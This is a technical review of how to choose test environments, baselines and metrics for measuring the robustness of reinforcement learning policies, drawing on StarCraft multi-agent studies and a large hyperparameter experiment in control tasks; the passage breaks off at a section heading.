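# Choosing test environments and baseline agents to measure the robustness of reinforcement learning policies

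## What a robustness evaluation measures and what the evaluator must choose

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Most agents learn in a simulator, where sensors are exact, motors respond at once and other agents behave consistently. Few of these conditions hold outside the simulator. A robustness evaluation measures how well a trained agent keeps working when its observations, its actions, its surroundings or the agents around it change. Engineers run these evaluations before they deploy a system, and researchers run them to compare training methods. In both cases, the result depends on what the evaluator decides before testing: where to test, which agents to test, how severe to make the changes and what to publish.

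### Policies, returns and perturbations

The standard model of the learning problem is the Markov decision process. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) writes it as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, p, r, \gamma \rangle$. Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of possible states and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible actions. The agent chooses one action, $a_t$, at every timestep $t$, when the current state is $s_t$. The environment then moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and the agent receives a reward $r_t$. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

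A policy, $\pi$, is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent turns what it observes into actions. An episode is one run of the task from a starting state to the end. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the later ones:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. For many tasks, evaluators instead report a success rate, which is the share of episodes in which the agent reached its goal.

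Both training and testing involve chance. A training seed is a number that fixes the random draws in a training run, so the same algorithm produces a different policy with a different seed. Starting states and noise also vary between test episodes, so evaluators switch learning off and average over many episodes. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used five training seeds and ran 20 test episodes per seed in each condition. Although this gives 100 episodes per condition, a claim about the algorithm rests on a sample of only five trained policies.

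In cooperative multi-agent learning, several agents act at once, each on its own partial observation, and share one reward. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a decentralized partially observable Markov decision process and test the team's joint policy.

Normal conditions are the environment as it was in training. A perturbation is a change made to test the policy. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) sorts perturbations by whether they change the observation that reaches the agent, the action on its way to the motors, or the environment itself, such as the length of a robot's torso or the strength of the wind. The change may be random, or an adversary may choose it to hurt the policy's performance as much as possible. The normal score is a policy's average return or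 success rate under normal conditions, and the perturbed score is the same average under the perturbation.

### Average case, worst case and the ground between

Let $J(\pi, u)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under perturbation $u$. A policy that withstands only one particular gust of wind is of little use, so the evaluator considers a set $\mathcal{U}$ of perturbations and needs a way to summarize $J$ across it.

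Average-case robustness weights each perturbation by its probability. Li and colleagues define robustness in this way, with a distribution $D$ over the set:

$$J_{\text{avg}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}\left[ J(\pi, u) \right]$$

Worst-case robustness is the lowest expected return anywhere in the set, however improbable the perturbation that causes it:

$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \inf_{u \in \mathcal{U}} J(\pi, u)$$

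Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure popular in finance, lies between the two. It is the average over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Let $Z = J(\pi, u)$ with $u$ random, and let $\text{VaR}_q(Z)$ be the value at the $q$-th quantile of $Z$, counting from the bottom. The definition in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) is then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha} \int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_q(Z)\, dq$$

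At $\alpha = 1$ this is the plain average, and as $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero it approaches the worst case.

Suppose that ten wind settings are equally likely. One policy returns 90 in five of them and 80, 80, 70, 40 and 10 in the rest. Its average is 73, its worst case is 10, and its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$ is 25, the mean of 40 and 10. A second policy returns 65 in every setting. It has a lower average but a better worst case and CVaR, so the choice between them depends on how serious the consequences of a low return are.

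CVaR also equals the lowest expected return that an adversary could cause by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if it can make each outcome at most $1/\alpha$ times as likely as before. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the adversary can make bad outcomes up to ten times as likely but cannot add new ones. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (2015) connected this interpretation to errors in the model of the environment.

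Published CVaR figures need some care because conventions differ. *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026) defines risk as the negative of return, so its $\text{CVaR}_{0.9}$ is the average over the hardest 10% of tasks, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.1$ in the formula above. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead takes the tail over single trajectories, which may be bad by chance even when no task is hard.

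A policy's worst-case score can be far below its normal score. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves, using only two possible environments, that the policy that is optimal in the normal one can have a worst case as bad, in order of magnitude, as that of an arbitrary policy.

The true worst case usually cannot be found. For attacks on observations, finding the worst perturbations is NP-hard, and the number of trajectories to check grows exponentially with the length of the episode, as *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) points out. Evaluators therefore approximate, and a published "worst case" is usually the worst result that one search found with a given amount of computation. To test changes in physical parameters such as mass and velocity, Li and colleagues drew 50 test runs at random from the permitted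 range and reported the lowest result. Fifty random draws will miss a dangerous region that covers 1% of the range about 60% of the time, since $0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$. The lowest result may also be due to bad luck, since each draw was run only once.

Another approach is to ignore the rarest perturbations. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) requires a classifier to be right under all but a small fraction of perturbations, on the grounds that a few rare events cause most of the drawbacks of worst-case training. CVaR with a small $\alpha$, by contrast, puts all its weight on those events.

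### What the evaluator decides

The formulas leave almost every choice to the evaluator, who must select the environment, the agent under test, the agent to compare it with, the type and size of the perturbation, the score, and which results to report.

Most tasks have an environment family, meaning all the maps, levels or road intersections of a given kind, from which the evaluator picks some test cases. The evaluator scores a policy on each test case, which is one fixed setting such as a StarCraft map, a starting state or an opponent.

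An evaluator must describe a perturbation in more detail than "noise". Chen and colleagues specify where each one enters, what it changes, how they construct it, its magnitude, how often they redraw it, a seed and, optionally, a schedule. Even with this detail, magnitudes are hard to compare across types of perturbation. In their test of a camera-guided robot policy inserting a battery into a computer mouse, the strongest blur altered the image by only 13% but cut performance to a third of normal. A brightness change altered the same frames seven times as much and barely affected performance. Perturbations matched by the amount of pixel change can therefore differ greatly in how much they harm the policy.

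Separate tests also do not predict what happens when perturbations occur together. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, ran six robot policies from the same starting states under six perturbations, one at a time and then all together. Some starting states passed every separate test but failed the combined one, while others failed at least one separate test but passed the combined one. These changes could cancel out, which would hide them in overall success rates. In one case, up to 29.0% of starting states changed outcome, although the share that passed every separate test was statistically indistinguishable from the share that passed the combined test.

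The choice of score can also change the conclusion. In a simulated drawer-opening task, Chen and colleagues found that two policies both scored 99.6% on performance, but one kept the strain on the arm's joints within budget in 84% of episodes and the other never did.

### The two jobs of a baseline agent

Evaluators use a baseline agent either to show that a weakness exists or as a comparison for a new method. Papers use the same term for both, but the two purposes call for different agents.

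To show a weakness, an evaluator needs a strong agent. If a mediocre agent fails when its sensors lag by a few timesteps, the reason may just be that it is mediocre. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore chose D4PG and DMPO, two learning algorithms that had top results on standard control tasks and that work on different principles. They left out SAC and PPO because they judged that thousands more runs would not justify the environmental impact. The selection is reasonable for their claim that strong algorithms struggle with delays, noise and similar problems, since two strong algorithms that struggle are good evidence whatever a third might do. It would be a poor selection for deciding which algorithm is the most robust.

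A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. *VanillaBench* (2026) documents this problem in image classification, where training for robustness tends to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. The loss looks small when the robust model is compared with a weak ordinary model. On all four of the paper's test tracks, the gap was also smaller against ordinary models of the same architecture than against the best ordinary model. Chen and colleagues report two gains for each kind of robust method, one over the algorithm it builds on and one over the average of the standard algorithms. The first comes closer to isolating the effect of the robustness technique, because the second also reflects the quality of the underlying algorithm.

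### A worked example: agent A and agent B

Suppose agent A succeeds in 95% of episodes in normal conditions and 60% under a perturbation, while agent B goes from 30% to 25%. There are three obvious ways to measure which is more robust: the perturbed score, the absolute drop (normal score minus perturbed score), and retention (perturbed score divided by normal score).

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
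|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed score | 60% | 25% | A |
| Absolute drop | 35 points | 5 points | B |
| Retention | 63% | 83% | B |

A is the better choice for deployment because it scores higher both with and without the perturbation. B has the smaller absolute drop partly because it had only 30 points to lose. Retention accounts for B's lower starting score, but it does not show which episodes B won before the perturbation. If those were the easy episodes, B may well still win them under a perturbation.

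In the extreme case, a model that answers at random does equally badly on clean and damaged inputs, so its retention is a perfect 1. *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) warns of this problem and recommends comparing retention only between models with similar normal scores. *Robust Onion* (2026), a study of object detectors, uses retention as its key metric on the ground that it is independent of absolute performance, but also reports a linear relationship between accuracy and retention across models. Retention can therefore be correlated with accuracy among real systems, even though its formula does not require this.

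Retention has a further defect in reinforcement learning: returns can be negative. In one robot-arm task the score is minus the distance to the goal, so that perfection is 0. An agent that slips from −1 to −2 has doubled its error, and its retention comes out at 200%. Chen and colleagues avoid this by putting all agents on one scale,

$$S = 100\,\frac{\bar{R} - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the agent's mean score and the two reference values are the same for every agent. For the robot arm $R_{\min}$ is −8.42, the score of a random policy, and $R_{\max}$ is 0. The slip from −1 to −2 becomes a fall from 88 to 76, a retention of 87%. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues faced a similar choice when they measured how quickly algorithms learn. They decided against dividing by each algorithm's own final performance, because that would have made comparison across algorithms hard. The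 simplest protection is the advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) to report the normal score beside the robust one. A reader who has both can work out the rest.

B's small drop is an example of a floor effect, the loss of information when nearly every agent fails. Under the heaviest image damage in *Robust Onion*, accuracy approaches zero, where good and bad detectors look the same. A floor can also distort a trend. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the lead of robust methods over standard ones shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest perturbations to 5.1 under the strongest, while the scores of both groups fell. The robust methods may lose some of their advantage under stronger perturbations, or the lower scores may leave less room for a difference.

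A ceiling effect occurs when nearly every agent succeeds, so the score no longer separates them. Sawada and Kasahara point out that robot policies ranging from about half a million parameters to several billion all reach roughly 95% on LIBERO, a common set of manipulation tasks, so their normal scores show little about how they differ. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) tried to rank 50 policies for keeping a simulated humanoid on its feet. In random testing, 36 of the policies never let it fall, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36.

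Evaluators want baselines that do well in normal conditions because their failures under perturbation are easier to interpret. If an agent's score falls from 95%, the perturbation is the likely cause, whereas an agent that starts at 30% was already failing and has less room to fall. However, this preference can bias the choice of agents. Li and colleagues found that normal scores track robustness under mild perturbations, and that the relationship weakens as the perturbations grow. Picking agents by normal score therefore tends to favour robust ones in a mild test, but it is a poor guide to how agents will do in a severe one.

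### Selection bias, innocent and otherwise

Selection bias is error that arises when someone picks environments, agents or results by a rule related to the outcome, even in good faith. If an evaluator tests ten agents that all have a true success rate of 80% for 20 episodes each and keeps the best, that agent's observed score will be about 93% on average. When the agent is tested again with no perturbation, its score will drop to around 80%. An evaluator who added a perturbation before the second test would wrongly attribute this 13-point drop to the perturbation. Running fresh test episodes after the selection would remove the error.

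Evaluators often choose policies and environments for convenience. Sawada and Kasahara tested policies that other groups had released already trained for the tasks in question, which saved them from training their own. Sometimes evaluators follow custom and test in the environments that earlier papers used, or in those where they developed their own method. Gu and colleagues complain that researchers often evaluate robust policies in one-off environments that may be "over-fitted to the proposed algorithms". Published suites with fixed tasks are one response to this problem. Some exclusions are sensible. Sawada and Kasahara left a seventh policy out of their main comparison and reported its results separately, because it takes a task number instead of a written instruction and so could not be affected by rewording the instruction.

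A choice made for a good reason can still bias an evaluation. Developers presumably release the policies that worked, so a sample of released policies will overrepresent successful ones. In deliberate cherry-picking, by contrast, the evaluator looks at the results and then reports the environments or agents that suit the claim. A reader who sees three environments in a paper usually cannot tell which of the two happened, but can rule out cherry-picking if the selection was fixed before there were any results. Sawada and Kasahara drew 10 of the 50 available starting states for each task at random, paired each with a preset perturbation, and fixed the whole list before they ran any policy.

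### Estimating performance or finding failures

Picking the hardest cases on purpose is sometimes exactly right. It depends on whether the test is meant to estimate typical performance or to find failures. Uesato and colleagues set the two tasks out formally. Let $X$ be a starting condition that the environment generates at random, let $Z$ stand for all remaining chance, and let $c(X, Z)$ be 1 if the agent fails catastrophically and 0 if it does not. Risk estimation seeks the failure probability

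$$p = \mathbb{E}[c(X, Z)]$$

and so needs cases in the proportions in which they occur. Failure search seeks any case with $c = 1$, in as few episodes as possible, and the more lopsided its selection the better. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) adds a task between them, which is to find the likeliest failure.

Confusing random testing with a search for failures can badly mislead an evaluator. A typical trained humanoid in Uesato and colleagues' experiments fell about once in 110,000 random episodes. An evaluator who ran 10,000 random episodes would have a better than 90% chance of seeing no fall and might call the agent safe. For their failure search, the researchers trained a predictor on the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fell far more often. For each episode, they sampled many starting positions and ran only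 the one with the highest predicted risk. The search took a median of 33 episodes to find a fall. Treating one in 33 as the agent's failure rate in random episodes would overstate that rate by a factor of more than 3,000.

Failure search tends to settle on a single failure and leave others unexplored, which *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) gives as a reason to estimate failure probabilities instead. The case it finds should also be solvable by at least one known policy, since otherwise the test itself may be at fault.

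An evaluator can estimate a failure rate from deliberately hard cases if they know how the selection differs from the natural distribution. Importance sampling draws starting conditions from a distribution $q$ that favours hard cases and multiplies each observed failure by $p_X(x)/q(x)$, the ratio of the natural probability density to the one used. The average of the weighted outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate $p$, as long as $q$ covers every condition in which the agent can fail. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's risk to within a factor of three at 95% confidence, compared with 510,000 with random testing. A set of maps or opponents that an evaluator chose by hand has no such weights. Failures on it are real, but the average score is an estimate only for those maps and opponents.

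## Choosing StarCraft maps and teams that win in normal conditions

Much of the research on the robustness of cooperative agents uses battles from StarCraft II. Researchers usually pick a few maps by hand and test teams that already win almost every battle on them. If such a team starts losing under a perturbation, the failure is easy to see. However, the results cover only tasks that the team had mastered, and the way researchers decide which teams are good enough to test can make performance appear to drop when it hasn't.

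### The benchmark and the algorithms

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) uses the game's battles without its economy. Each agent controls one unit, and the team tries to destroy an army run by the game's built-in AI. An agent observes the distance, relative position, health, shield and type of the units within its sight range, and it cannot message its teammates. At each timestep it can move in one of four directions, attack an enemy within range or stop. The team earns rewards for damage, kills and victory, up to 20 per episode, but most researchers focus on the win rate.

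*SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook et al., 2022) divides SMAC's 14 maps into three groups. On symmetric maps, both sides have the same units. On asymmetric maps, the enemy has at least one extra unit. "Micro-trick" maps require a particular tactic. On `corridor`, for example, six Zealots must block a narrow passage so that 24 Zerglings cannot surround them. Most map names list the units. On `2s3z`, each side has two Stalkers, which shoot, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. On `8m`, each side has eight Marines, and on `3s_vs_5z`, three Stalkers fight five Zealots.

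Most algorithms tested on these maps use centralized training with decentralized execution. During training, the algorithm can use every agent's observations and the full state of the battle, but at test time each agent acts only on its own observations. Since the team receives a single reward, the algorithm has to estimate how much each agent contributed to it.

Value decomposition networks (VDN) and QMIX both give each agent $i$ a network that estimates the value $Q_i$ of every action it could take. VDN adds up the agents' values to get the value for the team:

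$$Q_{\text{tot}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} Q_i$$

QMIX combines them with a second network, which can weight the agents differently as the battle changes. Its only restriction is that a rise in one agent's value must never lower the team's:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{\text{tot}}}{\partial Q_i} \geq 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Under either rule, if each agent takes its own highest-valued action, the team takes the joint action with the highest estimated value. MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, instead trains a network that outputs action probabilities for each agent. During training, a central "critic" network evaluates the agents' actions using the full state.

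### What four studies chose, and why

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues published *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which they believed was the first study of attacks on cooperative reinforcement learning teams. *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2022) added tests that corrupt rewards and actions. *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Liu, 2023) introduced an attack that can change which agents it targets at every timestep. *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (Qu, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) used StarCraft to evaluate a training method meant to make teams robust.

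| Study | Maps | Algorithms | Reason given for the maps | Reason given for the algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | `2s3z` | QMIX | None | An example of centralized training |
| Guo and colleagues | `2s3z`, `11m` | QMIX, MAPPO | Both sides have the same units | Popular |
| Zhou and Liu | `8m`, `2s3z`, `3s5z`, `3s6z` | QMIX, VDN | None | "Classical" methods; VDN left out on `3s6z` because it performed poorly |
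| Qu and colleagues | `3s_vs_5z` | QMIX, VDN | None, though they call the map hard | QTRAN left out because it performs poorly on SMAC |

Three of the four studies give no reason for choosing their maps, so readers have little basis for judging whether other maps would have given similar results.

The perturbations also differ. Lin and colleagues attacked one Stalker. They first used reinforcement learning to train a policy that chose the actions most damaging to the Stalker's team, then altered the Stalker's observations until its own network picked those actions. On average, the changes added up to 8.3 across 96 features, each ranging from −1 to 1.

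In their observation test, Guo and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method. If $a^*$ is the action that an agent would normally take given observation $o$, the altered observation is

$$\tilde{o} = o - \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_o Q(o, a^*)\right)$$

This shifts each feature by $\epsilon = 0.05$ in the direction that makes $a^*$ look worse. In the action test, one agent becomes a "traitor" trained to make the team lose. The reward test flips the sign of the highest 10% of rewards in each training episode, so it measures how an algorithm copes with corrupted training, while the other tests measure how a trained policy copes with a perturbation.

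Zhou and Liu search at each timestep for the agents and actions that would hurt the team most. They then change those agents' observations by at most 0.1 per feature to push them toward those actions. Qu and colleagues add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to the enemy positions that each agent observes.

| Study | Map | Algorithm | Normal win rate | Perturbation | Perturbed win rate |
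|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | `2s3z` | QMIX | 98.9% | One Stalker's observations | 0% |
| Guo and colleagues | `2s3z` | QMIX | 96.9% | Observations / rewards / actions | 9.4% / 0% / 0% |
| | `2s3z` | MAPPO | 100% | Same | 65.6% / 0% / 0% |
| | `11m` | QMIX | 100% | Same | 0% / 0% / 6.3% |
| | `11m` | MAPPO | 100% | Same | 31.3% / 0% / 0% |
| Zhou and Liu | `8m` | QMIX | 97% | Observations of one / two agents | 84% / 29% |
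| | `8m` | VDN | 100% | Same | 68% / 6% |
| | `2s3z` | QMIX | 97% | Same | 52% / 10% |
| | `2s3z` | VDN | 90% | Same | 52% / 6% |
| | `3s5z` | QMIX | 90% | Same | 32% / 0% |
| | `3s5z` | VDN | 84% | Same | 6% / 0% |
| | `3s6z` | QMIX | 90% | Same | 35% / 6% |
| Qu and colleagues | `3s_vs_5z` | QMIX, VDN | No number given | Noise on enemy positions | Graphs only |

Many of these drops are far too large to be chance, but the smaller differences are less certain. Guo and colleagues and Zhou and Liu ran 32 episodes per condition, so one battle changes the win rate by about three percentage points. Zhou and Liu also found that random noise sometimes raised the win rate and took this as a sign that some noise helps agents decide, but each increase amounted to one extra win. Guo and colleagues concluded that QMIX copes better with a traitor than MAPPO because QMIX won 6.3% of battles on `11m` and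 MAPPO won none, a difference of two wins. If two equally good teams had two wins between them, the same team would have both about half the time.

The map also affects how to interpret a defeat. Guo and colleagues made `11m` by adding an eleventh Marine to the team on `10m_vs_11m`, so that both sides would have equal numbers in the action test. On the original map, teams of ten beat eleven almost every time. Since ten loyal Marines can win this battle, a defeat for eleven Marines with one traitor shows a weakness in their policy.

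The `2s3z` results are harder to interpret. When Lin and colleagues made one Stalker act at random, the team won only 3.4% of 500 games, perhaps because four useful units were too weak against five. Their trained attack reduced the win rate to 0%, but random actions had left room for a drop of only 3.4 points. The average team reward showed a clearer difference, at 11.1 for random actions and 9.4 for the trained attack.

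### What a winning baseline gains and loses

None of the four studies sets a numerical minimum, but they mostly choose baselines that win in normal conditions. The main advantage is that a strong team's failures are easier to interpret.

A weak team can also make an attack less effective. Zhou and Liu's attack relies on an estimate of how each joint action affects the team's reward, which they learn by watching the team play. They suggest that VDN's poor play on `2s3z` made this estimate worse, which weakened the attack. If so, a weak team could look robust because the attacker's estimate was poor. However, their results only partly support this explanation. VDN was even weaker on `3s5z`, winning 84% of normal battles, yet the same attack on one agent cut its win rate there to 6%.

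The main disadvantage of testing only teams that win in normal conditions is that the results exclude weak methods and hard maps. Zhou and Liu omitted VDN on `3s6z`, which is reasonable if the aim is to show that competent teams can fail. But the map then cannot be used to compare VDN with QMIX, and the published results do not show how the weaker team would have reacted.

A method that does badly in one setting may still be robust in another. Qu and colleagues left QTRAN, a more flexible relative of VDN and QMIX, out of their StarCraft test but included it in a simulation of heating and cooling in buildings. They trained every algorithm in one climate and scored it, with higher scores being better. When only the season changed, the standard version of QTRAN came last of the three, with 0.816 against 0.877 for VDN and 0.895 for QMIX. When both climate and season changed, it came first, with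 0.654 against 0.440 and 0.478. QTRAN's poor performance in normal StarCraft conditions therefore doesn't show whether it would have been robust there.

Requiring a high win rate in normal battles can also exclude methods designed for robustness. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduces an attack that disrupts one agent's actions and then those of the teammates that respond. On the map `1c3s5z`, standard QMIX won 99.1% of normal battles and 59.2% under this attack. Two versions trained against adversaries, RARL and RAP, won about 84% of normal battles and about 76% under attack. A 90% threshold for normal battles would have excluded both, although they did better under attack. Their results varied a lot between training runs, especially RARL's, so the size of this advantage is uncertain.

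Maps with similar win rates in normal conditions can also have very different win rates under attack. In the same experiments, QMIX's normal win rate was between 97.6% and 99.2% on all six maps, but under the Wolfpack attack it ranged from 10.4% on `MMM` to 84.4% on `3s_vs_3z`. The researchers adjusted the attack's settings for each map, which may account for some of the spread. Even so, QMIX would have looked fairly robust or fragile depending on whether a study used only `3s_vs_3z` or only `MMM`.

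### How a threshold creates a false drop

A minimum win rate causes the same selection bias as picking the best of several agents if the evaluator uses the same episodes to qualify a team and to report its normal score. Suppose that a team has a true win rate of 85%. The evaluator runs 32 episodes and keeps the team if it wins at least 90% of them, which means at least 29. If $X$ is the number of wins, the probability of passing is

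$$P(X \geq 29) = \sum_{k=29}^{32} \binom{32}{k} 0.85^k \, 0.15^{32-k} \approx 0.27$$

The team passes about 27% of the time, and only when it has been lucky. Its average score when it passes is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{X}{32} \,\middle|\, X \geq 29\right] \approx 0.925$$

In a new set of episodes, it will win about 85% again. An evaluator who reports 92.5% as the normal score will therefore see an average drop of 7.5 points even without a perturbation.

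The bias is much smaller for stronger teams. A team with a true win rate of 95% passes about 93% of the time, and when it passes, its measured win rate averages 95.7%, or 0.7 points too high. If a perturbation lowers both teams' true win rates by 10 points, the stronger team will appear to lose 10.7 points and the weaker one 17.5, so the weaker team will look less robust even though both true drops are equal.

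Once a team has passed, the evaluator should again run fresh episodes, both with and without the perturbation, and set aside the qualifying score. The team should stay in the study even if its new win rate without the perturbation is below 90%, because dropping it would bring the bias back. Running more qualifying episodes also helps. With 320 episodes, a team with a true win rate of 85% would pass less than 1% of the time.

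A bias of this size could not explain the fall from 97% to 9% that Guo and colleagues found for QMIX. The bias matters more when a perturbation is mild or when researchers compare two methods that are a few points apart. Running fresh episodes does not restore the teams and maps that the threshold removed.

### Winning without looking

Ellis and colleagues found a different problem with the original maps. Unit types and starting positions are the same in every battle, so a team may be able to win by memorizing a sequence of actions. To test this, they trained teams whose agents received only their own identity, the current timestep, and the list of actions the game allowed then. The list reveals a little about enemies, since an agent can attack only those within range, but the agents received no other information about allies or enemies.

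These nearly blind teams, when trained with MAPPO, did as well as normal teams on `2s3z`, `3s5z`, `1c3s5z` and `bane_vs_bane`. On some other maps they won often, but less often than normal teams. Ellis and colleagues found only four maps on which neither MAPPO nor QMIX could learn a good policy when nearly blind: `corridor`, `5m_vs_6m`, `6h_vs_8z` and `3s5z_vs_3s6z`.

In a second experiment, they hid all the features of the battle and trained a new network to predict the team values that QMIX had learned. On every map they tested except `5m_vs_6m`, the typical error was less than 12% of the average value. The win rates of the nearly blind teams are stronger and more direct evidence that observations are often unnecessary. The timestep alone is a good predictor of how much reward is still to come, but the choice between two actions may depend on a small difference in value.

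These findings affect how to interpret a test that alters observations. Lin and colleagues reduced QMIX's win rate on `2s3z` to zero by changing what one Stalker observed, so their team did react to its observations. Yet Ellis and colleagues showed that a team can win on that map while ignoring almost all of its observations. The attack therefore exposed a weakness in QMIX's learned policy that the task did not require.

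On such a map, a training method could also score well by teaching agents to ignore what they see. A team that repeats a memorized sequence of actions has a retention of 100% however badly an attacker distorts its view of the enemy, but it would probably fail if the units started somewhere else. Evaluators can check for this by adding a baseline team that observes only the timestep. If that team wins, a high score under observation attacks on that map is poor evidence that a team can cope with bad information.

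Ellis and colleagues designed SMACv2 to remove this shortcut. It randomizes unit types and starting positions in each episode, and it replaces SMAC's fixed sight and attack ranges with the game's own. Their timestep-only team could not learn a good policy on any of the new maps.

### Whether newer studies have changed maps

Most of the recent studies still use the original maps. The six in the Wolfpack study include `2s3z` and `1c3s5z`, which nearly blind teams can win. *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation* (2025) uses two SMAC maps, along with a football simulator and a set of simple particle worlds. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the set-up of an earlier attack study, attacking one Stalker in a QMIX team on `2s3z`. Reusing a set-up makes results easier to compare but carries over any weakness in the original choice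 of map. Qu and colleagues' map, `3s_vs_5z`, is not among the four on which the nearly blind teams failed.

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used the same six maps as the Wolfpack study for their main results and added SMACv2. They also tested perturbations that change the battle itself, such as disabling one or two allied units at random or reducing the units' starting health. A memorized sequence of actions is less likely to work under these perturbations than under changes to observations. With one Marine disabled on `8m`, the team trained by their method still won 88.4% of battles, so this test case is winnable.

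The preference for winning teams may be one reason SMACv2 has not replaced the original maps. Ellis and colleagues found that standard algorithms struggled on many of the new maps, with very low win rates where the enemy had extra units. A 90% threshold would rule out many of the maps that best test the use of observations. But results at lower normal scores need more careful interpretation. On SMACv2, Lee and colleagues' method outperformed the others even without an attack, so its lead under attack may partly reflect that existing advantage.

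## How tuning changes a baseline: 82,620 experiments in four control environments

The StarCraft studies compared algorithms such as QMIX and MAPPO by name, but a team's behavior also depends on the algorithm's hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or network size that a researcher fixes before training. To measure how much these settings affect robustness, Li and colleagues trained three cooperative algorithms on 18 control tasks, changing one hyperparameter at a time, and tested the resulting teams under 13 kinds of perturbation. On half of the tasks, the hyperparameters mattered more than the choice of algorithm. A baseline may therefore lose to a new method because of its settings.

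### Four simulators modelled on real systems

Li and colleagues wanted tasks closer to deployment than the usual simulated benchmarks, so they took six from each of two robotics environments. In one, two robot hands, each with 24 degrees of freedom, push, stack, throw and catch objects. In the other, quadrotors fly in a swarm without hitting one another or obstacles. Both environments simulate the dynamics of physical robots, so a policy trained in them should also run on the real machine.

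They took three tasks from each of two environments that they describe as built from real-world data. In voltage control, 6 to 38 agents adjust solar inverters to keep the voltage of a power network within limits. In traffic control, agents run the signals at 25 intersections or set the speeds of cars driving in a line.

All four environments are still simulators, and the traffic one is the hardest to defend as realistic. The researchers used a synthetic grid of 25 intersections. They left out the task that models a real network of 28 intersections in Monaco because its agents differ in what they observe and which actions they can take.

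Most of the tasks need continuous actions, such as motor commands, so QMIX and VDN can't be used because they choose from a list of actions. The study used MAPPO, HAPPO and MADDPG. HAPPO is similar to MAPPO but is designed for teams whose members have different roles, and it gives each agent its own network. MADDPG trains each agent to output a single action and adds random noise to that action during training to make the agent explore.

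### Robustness during a disturbance, resilience after it

Li and colleagues separate two abilities that many papers treat as one. Robustness is the expected return while the perturbation is active. Resilience is the expected return after it has ended, starting from whatever state it left behind. If $\rho_u$ is the distribution of states in which perturbation $u$ leaves the team, then

$$J_{\text{res}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{u \sim D}\,\mathbb{E}_{s_u \sim \rho_u}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, s_0 = s_u\right]$$

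with no perturbation from $s_u$ onwards.

Two quadrotor examples show that a team can be robust or resilient without being both. Under small, hostile changes to their observations, one pair of quadrotors got close to their goals but kept drifting away. The pair flew to the goals easily once the changes stopped, so it was resilient but not robust. Another pair handled more and larger obstacles with only minor collisions. But when the researchers removed the extra obstacles and restarted this pair from its final position near the goal, the quadrotors accelerated too hard, overshot and struggled to settle. Normal episodes started farther away, so the policy had little practice with short approaches. A test that ended when the perturbation stopped would have missed this failure.

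### What the number 82,620 counts

Six of the 13 perturbations alter observations. They are random noise, a "greedy" attack that looks for the most disruptive change at each timestep, and an attack trained to do the most damage over a whole episode, each applied either weakly to all agents or more strongly to one. Another six do the same to actions, by mixing a harmful policy $\hat{\pi}$ into the agent's own:

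$$\epsilon\hat{\pi} + (1-\epsilon)\pi$$

Here $\epsilon$ is 0.1 for all agents or 0.2 for one. The last perturbation changes the environment itself, for example the size of obstacles or the demand for electricity.

Each team therefore has 27 scores: one normal, 13 for robustness and 13 for resilience. The 15 hyperparameters gave 34 versions to train, and training each on 18 tasks with 5 seeds produced 3,060 teams. With 27 scores per team, that makes 82,620 evaluations. The work took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors, which few groups could afford to repeat.

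### Normal performance as a predictor of robustness

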